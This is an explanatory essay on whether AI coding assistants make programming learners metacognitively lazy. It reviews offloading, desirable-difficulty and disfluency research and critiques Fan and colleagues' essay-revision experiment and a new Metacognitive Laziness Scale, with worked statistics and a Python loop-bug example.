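# Do AI Coding Assistants Make Learners Metacognitively Lazy?

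## Learning to program with an AI assistant: the background

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes, completes, explains or repairs computer code on request. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text and code to predict what comes next. Many people learning to program now use these assistants, and a beginner can often get working code for an introductory exercise by pasting in the question. Teachers and researchers worry about how this affects learners' thinking. A learner who stops planning and checking may hand in correct work but be unable to write the program alone. Some researchers call leaving that planning and checking to the AI "metacognitive laziness".

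Lepp (2026), in *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs*, surveyed 369 adults, about 37 years old on average, at the end of two online Python courses for beginners taught in Estonian. In the four-week course, 75.9% had used generative AI at least once, as had 82.4% in the eight-week course. Most of these users wanted help finding and fixing errors, and only 11 to 12% of these users said they had used AI to get code solutions. The true share may well be higher, because respondents were describing their own behaviour in courses that advised them to work independently. Only 10% of respondents in the shorter course and 19% in the longer one used AI weekly or almost weekly.

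### Chat, autocomplete and agents

Assistants come in three forms, which differ in how much work remains for the person at the keyboard.

In a chat window such as ChatGPT's, the learner has to describe a problem or paste it in, read the answer, and carry it back into the program. How much other work is left to the learner depends on the request. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, sorted the requests of students at a Japanese university into ten kinds. These include questions about what a concept means or what the task requires, requests for code or a repair, and requests for an explanation of code that already works. A student who asks what an error message means still has to fix the error, while one who pastes in the whole exercise and asks for the program only has to copy the result.

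Autocomplete works inside the editor. Girke (2026), in *AI as a Tutor for Efficient Data Analysis*, gives the example of GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the user types. A suggestion can appear without the learner asking for it, and before they have decided what the line should do. The learner then accepts, changes or rejects it. They still put the program together and run it.

A coding agent does much more on its own. Girke's example is Claude Code, which reads and edits a project's files directly. *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (Brown University, 2026) describes users outlining a task in plain English and getting workable code in minutes, sometimes seconds. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and correct the faults with little input. The learner states a goal at the start and judges the result at the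 end, and nothing forces them to judge it carefully.

These are ways of working more than separate products. Copilot also has a chat window, and a student can ask an agent to explain a file without changing it. The tool a class used is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking the students did.

### Where the thinking enters

Take an exercise that Loksa and Ko (2016), in *The Role of Self-Regulation in Programming Problem Solving Process and Success*, gave to beginners: from a list of test grades, calculate the class average for the passing grades, meaning those of 70 or above. Loksa and Ko divide the work of solving such a problem into six activities: interpreting the problem, looking for similar problems, looking for a solution, evaluating that solution before coding it, writing the code, and evaluating what one has written. Split a little differently, so that predicting, debugging and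 reflecting stand on their own, the work looks like this:

| Step | On the passing-grades exercise | Planning, monitoring or evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the task | Notice that only some grades count; ask whether 70 means points or per cent | Monitoring one's reading of the task |
| Plan | Recall a program that averaged all the grades; decide to add a check for 70 | Planning what to do and in what order |
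| Write | Turn the plan into a loop, a condition and a running total | Monitoring which parts are complete |
| Predict | Work through the grades 60, 70 and 90 by hand and expect the answer 80 | Monitoring one's understanding of the code |
| Test | Run the program on those grades, then on a class where nobody passed | Evaluating whether the program is right |
| Debug | Find that the program divided by three grades when only two had passed | Monitoring whether one's explanation fits the failure; planning a repair |
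| Reflect | Note that an average over part of a list needs its own count | Evaluating the method, for next time |

Learners don't always follow this order. After a failed test, a learner may go back to the plan or to the wording of the task.

Beginners skip a good deal of this without any AI. Loksa and Ko asked 37 students, none of them past a second programming course, to think aloud while they solved problems of this sort in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Only 15 of them said anything that showed they were re-examining what a problem asked for. Participants often began coding before they understood the task and had to stop partway. One was writing a loop to find when a population doubles and stopped in the middle to work out what number the loop should run to. Self-regulation helped only when students already had enough programming knowledge to solve the problem. A fair comparison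 would therefore set a learner who uses an assistant against a real beginner working without one, who plans inconsistently and sometimes lacks the knowledge that would make planning useful.

An assistant changes which of these steps the learner goes through. Suppose the first draft of the program divides by the number of all the grades. For 60, 70 and 90, it prints 53.3. The learner expected 80, so they look for the cause. If an agent writes, runs and repairs the program, the learner never sees this wrong result.

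### Metacognition, self-regulated learning and critical thinking

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition into research on thinking in the 1970s. He used it to mean knowledge or mental activity that "takes as its object, or regulates, any aspect of any cognitive enterprise". If a student adds up the passing grades and gets the wrong total, the adding is cognition, and noticing that they do not know why the total is wrong is metacognition. *Metacognition and Self-Regulation in Programming Education* (Loksa, Margulieux and colleagues, 2022) explains that Flavell's theory centres on what people know about tasks, themselves and strategies, and on how that knowledge interacts with their goals and experiences, but does not set out a process by which people regulate their thinking.

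The educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman described self-regulated learning as a cycle with three phases. In forethought, the learner analyses the task, guided by beliefs about whether it is worth doing and whether success is likely. In performance, the learner does the task while observing and controlling their own work. In self-reflection, the learner judges the result and reacts to it, and this reaction shapes the forethought for the next task. A programming student goes through this cycle over a whole course, within one exercise, and when working on a single bug.

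Loksa, Margulieux and colleagues note that some definitions of metacognition include self-regulation, while others treat metacognition as part of self-regulation. They also explain why both are hard to measure. The process takes place inside the head, and asking people to report it aloud means interrupting them when the task already demands most of their attention. Questionnaires depend on what learners remember and are willing to admit. Logs of conversations with an assistant avoid relying on self-reports, but Ma and colleagues point out that two students may send much the same request for a fix, one after diagnosing the problem and the other without trying to.

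Critical thinking is an even looser idea, roughly the habit of questioning a claim and weighing the reasons for it before accepting it. Studies of AI use often measure it with self-report surveys. In the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, a widely used survey of study habits developed by Paul Pintrich and colleagues, students rate statements about how often they question what they hear or read in a course. In other surveys, people report how much effort they put into checking an AI's answer. Both kinds of score record what people believe they do. Testing whether they would catch a wrong answer requires a task that contains wrong answers.

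### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer (using a skill in situations unlike the practice). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. The paper reviews decades of experiments on movement and memory, in which either one sometimes changes without the other.

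Performance during practice can understate learning, as it did in a 1969 ladder-climbing experiment. One group rested more than it practised, and the other practised more than it rested. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but the tired group had caught up by a later test, so its training scores had hidden much of what it was learning. Performance can also overstate learning. Practising the same thing repeatedly usually improves results within the session, but spreading the practice out usually produces better retention. Learners tend to mistake smooth performance during practice for learning, which can lead them to prefer the less effective method.

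An AI assistant directly raises a student's performance by doing part of the work. A correct program written with one is weak evidence of what the student could do alone, since the student may understand every line of it or none. Telling these cases apart requires testing the student without the assistant.

Ordinary course marks often fail to do this. In Lepp's shorter course, AI users averaged 9.79 out of 10 on the weekly tests and non-users 9.86. This small gap offers little reassurance, because participants took the tests at home without supervision, Lepp used each person's best attempt, and a few respondents said they had used AI to answer the questions. Almost everyone also scored near full marks, which left hardly any room for a difference to appear.

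The timing of the test also matters. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, a score from five minutes after practice still counts as performance, even if the AI is switched off. A test weeks later, on different problems, comes closer to measuring learning.

### Random assignment, effect sizes and confidence intervals

Even a good unassisted test can mislead if the two groups differed from the start. In Lepp's shorter course, non-users completed an average of 2.09 of the six optional exercises, and AI users completed 0.96. Using AI may have made people less inclined to do extra work, or people who enjoy programming exercises may do more of them and want less help. A survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers can separate them through random assignment, in which they choose by chance who gets the assistant, so that differences in enthusiasm, earlier experience and everything else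 tend to even out between the groups.

Imagine 100 students whom a researcher splits at random into two groups of 50. One group practises with an assistant and the other without. A week later all of them take the same test with no AI. The assistant group averages 60 points out of 100 and the other group 66. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Say it is 12 points in both groups; if the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students lie within 12 points of their group's average. The effect size known as Cohen's *d* is the gap between the groups in units of that spread:

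*d* = (66 − 60) / 12 = 0.5

Put another way, the average student who practised without AI outscored about 69% of those who practised with it. Hedges' *g*, which many papers report, is the same quantity with a correction for small samples; here it is 0.496. Dividing by the SD lets us compare a study that used a 100-point exam with one that used a ten-question quiz. The comparison is rough because the same gap in points gives a larger effect size in a class of students with similar ability.

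A different 100 students would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is 12 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from roughly 1 to 11 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference.

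With only 10 students in each group and the same 6-point gap, the interval widens to about −5 to 17 points. Because the interval includes zero, a paper would report no statistically significant difference, and a hasty reader might conclude that the assistant did no harm. But the data fit a 12-point loss as well as they fit no loss.

### Thinking less, learning less, and the link between them

The complaint that AI makes learners lazy, and that they lose skill as a result, runs together three questions that need different evidence.

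One question is whether learners think less when an assistant is available. Recordings, logs and questionnaires provide evidence on this, with the weaknesses already described. Thinking less would not be bad in itself. A student who no longer puzzles over the punctuation of a loop might spend that effort on designing the program, or might have dropped a chore that taught very little.

Researchers can test whether students learn less with an AI assistant by randomly assigning some of them to use one, then comparing all the students' scores on an unassisted test. They don't need to observe how the students were thinking.

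The hardest question is whether thinking less causes the lower scores. Suppose that the assistant group in the imaginary experiment also planned less. Something else might explain both the reduced planning and the lower scores. Those students might have finished sooner and so practised for less time, typed less code, or met fewer errors. The experiment randomized who had the assistant, but not who planned. Comparing students within the assistant group who planned with those who did not does not solve this, because students who know more programming may both plan more and score higher.

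A better design gives everyone the same assistant but requires a random half to write a plan and predict the program's output before any code appears. If that half does better on an unassisted test, a lack of planning and predicting becomes a much more plausible cause. The researchers would still have to keep practice time equal, since writing a plan takes time, and extra time on a problem can itself improve learning.

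## How handing over reasoning could weaken learning

Learners who use an assistant may learn less because they think less. Under the proposed explanation, the assistant makes answers easy to get, so the learner skips planning and looking for errors. The code is tidy and runs, and reading it feels like understanding it, so the learner overestimates what they know. They also miss the practice they needed, so they start the next exercise no better prepared and ask the assistant again.

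Most of the theory behind this chain is older than AI assistants. It comes from experiments with keystrokes, maps and typefaces, and some of it has held up much better than the rest.

### One bug, handled three ways

Suppose an exercise asks for a program that deletes every word shorter than three letters from a list. A beginner writes this in Python:

```python
words = ["a", "an", "cat", "horse"]
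for w in words:
    if len(w) < 3:
        words.remove(w)
print(words)
```

Only "cat" and "horse" should remain, but the program prints "an", "cat" and "horse", with no error message. Python's loop tracks its position in the list. At the first position it finds "a" and removes it, and the other words all move up one place, so "an" is now first. The loop then goes to the second position, which now holds "cat", so it never checks "an". The fault is easy to miss because it appears only when two short words are side by side. If "cat" came between "a" and "an", the program would give the right answer.

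A learner debugging alone has to work out why "an" was left in the list. They may first suspect the length test, but "an" has two letters, so the test should catch it. They add a line that prints each word as the loop reaches it and get "a", "cat", "horse", which shows that the loop skipped "an". They see why when they cross out "a" on paper and move the remaining words up one place. They then choose a repair, such as building a new list of the words to keep, and may learn not to change a list while looping over it. A beginner can also get stuck at any of these steps.

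If the learner pastes in the program and asks for a working version, the assistant might change the second line to `for w in words[:]:` so that the loop goes through a copy of the list. The learner runs the program, sees the right words and moves on, perhaps without ever looking at the three-character change.

The learner could instead ask why "an" is still there and get an explanation of the shifting positions without any code. They would still have to follow the explanation and write the fix, but they would not have made their own guess about the cause or thought of a way to check it.

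| Mental step | Learner debugs | Assistant fixes | Assistant explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that "an" should have gone | Yes | Yes, unless a coding agent ran the program | Yes |
| Guess at a cause | Yes | No | No |
| Look for evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Understand why the loop skips a word | Yes, if the search succeeds | Only if the learner studies the change | Yes, if the learner follows the explanation |
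| Choose and write a repair | Yes | No | Yes |
| Draw a rule for next time | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps, or the assistant supplies it |

The last column depends heavily on the learner. Someone who stops to work out what would happen with three short words in a row still does much of the thinking, while someone who skims does hardly any. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), an introductory programming student who used AI extensively described getting explanations without doing the work: "I gain more knowledge, but less skill."

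### From an easier answer to lost practice

Asking for the fix is a form of cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as using physical action to change what a task requires so that it takes less mental work. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting the head to read a rotated word. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* explains that, in their model, people decide whether to use an aid based on what they believe about their own ability and about the aid. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, note that people have systematic biases in when they offload, and that these biases are associated with misjudging their own ability.

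In experiments reviewed in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, people offloaded more when a tool responded quickly and took fewer steps to use. By that reasoning, learners would ask an assistant inside the editor for help more often than one in a separate browser window.

None of this is harmful in itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) calls the harmful kind "answer offloading", where learners hand over the work that a task exists to teach. In the word-list exercise, looking up the name of the `remove` command does little harm. Handing over the diagnosis does more harm if the exercise is meant to teach how loops work. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) treats the metacognitive laziness reported by Fan and colleagues as this kind of harmful offloading.

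Learners may accept an assistant's fix without checking it because the code is easy to read. In 2007, the psychologist Adam Alter and colleagues proposed that disfluency, the feeling that something is hard to process, makes people doubt their first answer and think more analytically. Tidy code from an assistant would not produce that feeling. Another possible reason is trust. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept output from a system that looks competent with little scrutiny, even when it conflicts with what the user knows.

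Handing over reasoning could then create an illusion of understanding. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, point out that rereading a chapter makes it familiar, which readers mistake for comprehension. Readers may also recall ideas only because of cues that will be missing later. A learner looking at the repaired loop has the code, the explanation and the correct output on one screen, but will have none of these in an exam that starts with an empty editor.

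Bjork and Bjork distinguish a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, from its storage strength, which is how firmly it connects with everything else the person knows. Storage strength slows forgetting, but current performance depends only on retrieval strength, so smooth practice can mislead learners about how much they will remember. In one experiment they describe, people practised three keystroke patterns and then predicted their scores for the next day. People who had practised the patterns in mixed order predicted quite accurately, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were markedly overconfident.

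Students make similar errors in classrooms. Brcic and Frljic (2026), in *The Effortless Trap*, cite a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in demanding, active classes learned more but believed they had learned less. Students using AI may also misjudge how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), students reading short pieces of code with an assistant found the task easier, but an objective measure of their workload rose by 11.2%. That result fits the illusion of understanding, but it casts some doubt on the first link in the chain, which assumes that effort actually falls.

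Handing over reasoning could weaken learning by taking away practice. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow a learner down during practice but improve what they retain. The most relevant one here is the generation effect, in which people remember an answer or procedure better in the long run if they produce it than if someone shows it to them. Bjork and Bjork add that even a wrong attempt can make later study more effective. A learner who wrongly blames the length test before reading the explanation might remember the explanation better than one who asked for it immediately.

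In the last step of the chain, the learner asks the AI for help again. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) reports that people tend to offload more than they need to and keep doing so once they have started. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people planned routes on maps and could mark the maps with a pen. The pen improved their planning only on difficult maps, but they used it on easy ones too, especially if they had done the difficult ones first. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine AI use could grow into a "cognitive debt cycle", in which weaker habits of thought lead to more reliance. Their survey of 299 students can show that heavy users report less reflection, but not that one leads to the other over time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental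 evidence that people give up sooner after AI help.

### When handing work over helps

Cognitive load theory, developed by the educational psychologist John Sweller and others, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) describes the theory's three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material. To understand the faulty loop, for example, a learner must keep track of the position, the current word and the changing list. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation and does not help learning. Germane load is the work that builds understanding, such as explaining a step to oneself.

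On this view, a beginner who debugs alone may spend most of their attention on things that don't matter, such as a misplaced colon or a mistaken idea about what `len` does. Worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions, let beginners focus on the method. Brcic and Frljic say that these examples help novices most, particularly after a real attempt at the problem. An assistant can produce one for almost any exercise. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) interprets some students as using AI code this way, letting the AI write it but still evaluating and refining the result.

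But a learner with attention to spare may not use it on the loop. Yan and colleagues accept that offloading can free working memory, but warn that a lighter load does not necessarily bring deeper engagement. A randomized experiment outside programming shows that it sometimes can. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored higher on tests taken without it, and had spent more time reading and searching and less time writing. A smaller gain remained a week later, lasting among students who had used the AI as a tutor and fading among those who had it write for them.

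Calculators are an earlier case of students handing part of their work to a tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It calls the claim that generative AI will have a different effect a hypothesis with limited support so far. The comparison is limited, though, because a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while an assistant can do both.

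Struggle can also waste time. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, says that generating an answer helps only if the learner has the knowledge and cues to succeed. A beginner who doesn't know that removing a word moves the others could stare at the loop for an hour and learn nothing about lists. Loksa and Ko saw something similar in beginners working without AI, whose self-regulation helped only when they knew enough programming to use it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) traces the problem to the assistance dilemma, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven's 2007 term for how too little help leaves students stuck while too much replaces the thinking they need to do.

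Teachers who favour struggle often cite "productive failure", in which students attempt a hard problem before anyone teaches them the method. Brcic and Frljic estimate its benefit at about *d* = 0.36, rising to 0.58 where the lesson follows the design closely. Because students in those lessons are taught the method after their attempt, the result supports trying first and then getting an explanation, which an assistant could provide. It is much weaker support for leaving a beginner alone with a bug.

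How much offloading harms memory seems to depend on what people are trying to do. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three experiments by Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved performance on the task but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test and had to offload anyway, this drop almost disappeared. Florean and colleagues add that some reported side effects of offloading have failed to replicate, and that worries about long-term harm are mainly speculative.

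### The trouble with disfluency

The alarm theory is the weakest part of the argument. Its best-known evidence is an experiment in which 40 Princeton students each tried three puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who saw the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, while those who saw a normal font solved 1.90.

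Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.42 with the hard-to-read font and 1.43 with the normal one. They traced the original result to a single puzzle, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved, compared with half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students. The comparison group in the first experiment was probably unusually weak by chance.

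Alter and colleagues also reported that difficult fonts improved reasoning with syllogisms, short arguments whose logic people have to judge. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project found an effect of *d* = −0.03 on this task, compared with 0.64 in the original study. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the effect might exist only among people who are good with numbers and found that it did not.

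The results for learning are similar. Xie and colleagues pooled 25 articles with 3,135 participants and found that making texts harder to read or hear made no difference to recall (*d* = −0.01) or transfer (*d* = 0.03). Critics have since reported errors in how the team coded studies and calculated effects, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

A hard-to-read font is a poor stand-in for a bug because it gives the reader no information about the problem, whereas a leftover "an" shows the learner that something is wrong and gives them somewhere to start. The failed replications therefore undermine the idea that a feeling of difficulty is enough to make people think, but they don't show that meeting errors is useless. Making an assistant's answers harder to read probably wouldn't make learners examine them more closely. Handing over reasoning could still weaken learning even if a feeling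 of difficulty doesn't prompt thought, since a learner may skip the diagnosis simply because the assistant has already done it.

In the same meta-analysis, people expected to remember less from harder texts (*d* = −0.43), but they remembered about as much from them as from easier ones. The easier texts therefore raised people's confidence without improving their memory, as the illusion of understanding requires.

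### What unassisted tests should show

Both accounts predict that someone who pastes in a fix without reading it will learn little. An experiment in which most people do this can therefore show that copying teaches very little, but not which account is right. Both also predict that an explanation should help more than fruitless searching when a bug is far beyond the learner, and that more experienced programmers need less support.

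The disagreement is about beginners facing a problem they could just about solve. If the generation effect dominates, those who find the skipped word themselves should do better on a later unassisted test than those who read an explanation. If cognitive load matters more, the readers should do at least as well, and in less time. The readers could also score higher the same afternoon but lower a few weeks later. Desirable difficulties could explain that reversal, but cognitive load gives no reason to expect it, provided the readers understood the explanation.

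If the chain holds, losses should also be largest on questions that test whatever the learner handed over. After weeks of asking an assistant for fixes, a student might read a correct loop without trouble but fail to work out why a loop that adds words to the list it is going through never stops. If offloading instead frees attention for harder work, students should remember fewer details, such as the names of commands, but get better at planning programs.

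Researchers can test the illusion separately by asking learners to predict their scores. Assistant users should overestimate their scores by more than other learners do. If they score lower but predict this accurately, lost practice may still explain the harm, but misjudgement does not. If Grinschgl and colleagues' result carries over to programming, learners who know from the start that they will be tested without AI should lose less than learners who do not expect the test.

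## The experiment that named metacognitive laziness, and attempts to measure it

The term metacognitive laziness comes from an experiment in which students wrote an essay rather than code. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (*British Journal of Educational Technology*, 2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues found that students who revised with ChatGPT improved their essays more than the other students did, but learned about as much as the others. The researchers inferred laziness from the order in which students moved between the pages and tools on their screens, not from these results.

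They define metacognitive laziness as depending on AI, offloading metacognitive work to it, and "less effectively associating responsible metacognitive processes with learning tasks". An example of the last part is a student who finishes a paragraph and asks a chatbot what to change instead of checking it against the assignment. The student has not evaluated their own writing, or at least has not visibly done so.

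### One essay and four kinds of help

The 117 university students were 22.6 years old on average and wrote in English, a second language for all of them. In the first two hours, they all read about AI, scaffolding and differentiated teaching (adapting lessons to different pupils), and wrote an essay of 200 to 400 words that combined the three topics to describe education in 2035. The four randomly assigned groups got different help only in the third hour, when they revised their essays.

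The control group revised alone. The ChatGPT group could chat with ChatGPT 4.0, which already had the readings, the scoring rubric and the student's essay. The researchers had instructed it to give advice but not write the essay. The expert group chatted live with a professional editor who had taught academic writing for four semesters. The checklist group had tools that gave feedback on grammar, academic style, originality and structure. GPT-4 produced some of this feedback, although KQED's article *'Metacognitive Laziness'* described the checklist group as working without AI.

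Students took a knowledge test on AI in education before the task and again within a day of finishing. A transfer test then asked about AI in healthcare. They also rated their interest and effort. The essay scores are out of 25:

| Group | Essay before revision | Essay after | Gain | Knowledge gain (percentage points) | Transfer test (%) | Self-rated effort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
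| No support | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 78.5 | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 19.3 | 78.2 | 3.9 |
| Human expert | 14.9 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Checklist | 14.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 16.1 | 77.7 | 3.9 |

(The published table repeats 14.4 as the checklist group's final score, apparently by mistake; 15.8 follows from the gain. The paper also gives 30 controls and 27 checklist users in one place, and the reverse in another.)

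The ChatGPT group gained 1.97 points more than the controls, 2.12 more than the expert group and 2.20 more than the checklist group. All three differences were statistically significant, and the difference from the controls is an effect of about *d* = 0.73. But part of the lead arose because the ChatGPT group happened to start with the weakest essays, and weak scores tend to move towards the average anyway. The group finished only 0.85 points ahead of the controls, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, of about −0.6 to 2.3 points. Some of the improvement also wasn't the students' own work. Fan and colleagues saw some of them paste in ChatGPT's example sentences to satisfy the rubric.

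Neither test of knowledge showed a significant difference. The ChatGPT group gained almost the same amount of knowledge as the controls, and the interval around the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 7 better. The experiment gives no sign that students learned less with ChatGPT, but it was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on learning. The tests covered facts about AI, and students had done most of their reading before any group received help. The ChatGPT group handed over the work of revising in the third hour, but nobody asked these students to revise another essay alone. A programming study would have the same flaw if it let students debug with an assistant and then tested them on the history of Python instead of on debugging alone.

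The four groups did not differ significantly in reported interest, felt competence, effort or pressure, and the controls reported the least interest. These reports also don't support the suggestion, in the word "laziness", that students cared less or tried less. Yet a later paper by Yan and colleagues cites what appears to be this experiment for the claim that handing metacognition to AI can "stunt intrinsic motivation".

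### From clicks to thinking

That leaves the process data. Software recorded page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, and Fan and colleagues sorted these into actions such as reading the rubric or writing. They then matched sequences of actions to mental processes using a fixed list of patterns, including these:

| What the student did | Process recorded |
|---|---|
| Opened the instructions or the rubric | Orientation |
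| Made a plan in the planner tool | Planning |
| Looked at the timer, or reread their own notes | Monitoring |
| Left the essay for the instructions, then went back to it | Evaluation |
| Opened the checklist while writing | Evaluation |
| Chatted with ChatGPT or the expert | Other |

Under the rules in the last two rows, a student who pressed the checklist's feedback button got credit for evaluating, but one who asked ChatGPT whether the third paragraph met the rubric did not, because every chat counted as "other". The method therefore missed any evaluating that students did inside the chat. As this coding would lead us to expect, the evaluation count rose during revision for the checklist group but not for the ChatGPT group.

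In other respects, the counts don't look like laziness. The ChatGPT group went back to the instructions and rubric more often than the controls while revising, and did as much planning and monitoring. It read less than the controls, but so did the expert group. KQED nevertheless reported that the AI group spent less time evaluating their essays and making sure they understood the assignment. The paper's discussion comes closer to KQED's account, describing fewer metacognitive processes in the ChatGPT group than in the expert and checklist groups. However, its statistical tests of the counts compared each supported group only with the controls.

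The main evidence comes from maps of how students moved from one process to the next. Each arrow on a map carries a transition probability:

*p*(A → B) = times B came directly after A / times anything came directly after A

Fan and colleagues highlighted the transitions between activities whose frequency differed by more than 10 percentage points between groups. Students with ChatGPT went back and forth among writing, evaluation and the chat window, while the control group moved more among writing, the readings and the instructions.

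Some of that difference is built into the comparison, since the controls had no chat window to return to. If a student leaves her draft 20 times, ten times for the readings and ten for the instructions, the map's arrows from writing to each have a probability of 0.5. If she has a chatbot and makes the same 20 trips plus 20 more to the chat, both probabilities fall to 0.25, although she consults the readings and instructions as often as before. This could explain why the ChatGPT group's map showed a weaker link between instructions and writing even though the group opened the instructions more often than the controls did.

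Comparing ChatGPT with the human expert avoids this problem, because both groups had someone or something to chat with. Students with the expert moved more between writing and the readings, and between orientation and evaluation, and did not get into the same closed loop between chatting and revising. This is the best evidence in the paper that an AI helper in particular separates revising from checking.

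The evidence is still thin. The comparison is between groups of 35 and 25 students, and a 10-point threshold is not a significance test. ChatGPT answered within 10 to 30 seconds, and the researchers restricted it to the task, while conversations with the expert were open. The expert may also have told students to go back to the readings. If so, the extra links on the expert group's map would reflect a good teacher's prompting as much as the students' self-regulation. One difference is in the opposite direction, since students with ChatGPT were more likely than either the controls or the expert group to go from planning to reading, which Fan and colleagues interpret as more targeted reading.

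Returning to the chatbot repeatedly also doesn't have to mean that a student has stopped thinking. *How Students Prompt ChatGPT for Creative Problem-Solving* analysed the conversations of 77 university students working on an open-ended problem. The better performers sent more prompts (*d* = 0.82) and used them to monitor and steer the ideas ChatGPT produced, while weaker performers treated it as a source of information. Fan and colleagues' map records only that a chat took place, so on a similar map the better performers might well have looked lazier.

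Fan and colleagues are more careful than many who cite them. They write of "potential" metacognitive laziness and list the lack of a targeted, mature measure of it among the study's limitations.

### Feeling easy and judging badly

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* also relies on an earlier experiment about how hard a task feels. In *ChatGPT improves creative problem-solving performance in university students*, Urban, Děchtěrenko and colleagues (2024) gave students a problem with no single correct answer. According to the summary of a talk on the study, *ChatGPT Improves Creative Problem-Solving Performance* (2024), students with ChatGPT produced better, more elaborate and more original solutions. They found the task easier and less mentally demanding, but no more interesting. Fan and colleagues add that students tended to rate their own work more highly the more useful they found ChatGPT,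 which made the ratings less accurate.

This looks like the illusion of understanding, but produced by a helpful tool instead of familiar text. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) uses "metacognitive laziness" to mean accepting quick, fluent answers without checking them. Its explanation is much like that of the disfluency theory, whose best-known experiments failed to replicate.

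A later study measured the misjudgement directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on college students' mathematical creativity*, gave 124 students open-ended mathematics tasks, such as drawing as many shapes as possible with an area of 2 cm². Sixty of them had ChatGPT. Afterwards everyone rated the variety, number and originality of their solutions from 1 to 100, and the researchers calculated a bias index:

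bias = (self-rating − actual performance) / 100

A student who rates her originality at 80 when her score converts to 50 has a bias of 0.3. Both groups overestimated themselves on average. The average bias was 0.12 with ChatGPT and 0.15 without it for variety, 0.26 and 0.30 for number of correct answers, and 0.29 and 0.22 for originality. None of these differences was significant, although a heading in the paper claims that ChatGPT makes students overestimate their creativity.

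That claim comes from correlations within the ChatGPT group. Students who found ChatGPT more useful tended to overestimate more their variety (*r* = 0.42) and originality (*r* = 0.46), but not their number of correct answers. Perhaps they mistook the tool's help for their own ability. But the researchers acknowledge that students who thought they had done very well may have rated the tool more generously afterwards.

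Students with ChatGPT again found the tasks easier and reported less mental effort, but they took 72 minutes on average, compared with 60 for the others. They might have been making little effort, or they might have used the spare mental capacity to consider more options. A rating of mental effort can't distinguish the two or show whether the effort went into planning and checking.

### A questionnaire for laziness

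In May 2026, Dizon, Mendoza and colleagues published the Metacognitive Laziness Scale, the first instrument designed specifically to measure metacognitive laziness. Students rate six statements from 1 ("not at all true of me") to 5 ("very true of me"). Dragan Gašević, who co-authored the original experiment, also worked on the scale.

The team adapted its items from an existing scale of work avoidance, the wish to get through schoolwork with as little effort as possible. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, an item about choosing easy options in school became one about choosing AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". Another new item is "I don't develop my own study strategies when I can use AI instead."

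The researchers invited 316 health students at a Hong Kong university to take part, and 144 completed the survey. The average score was 2.70. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different items move together, was .95 out of a possible 1. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha works out as

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

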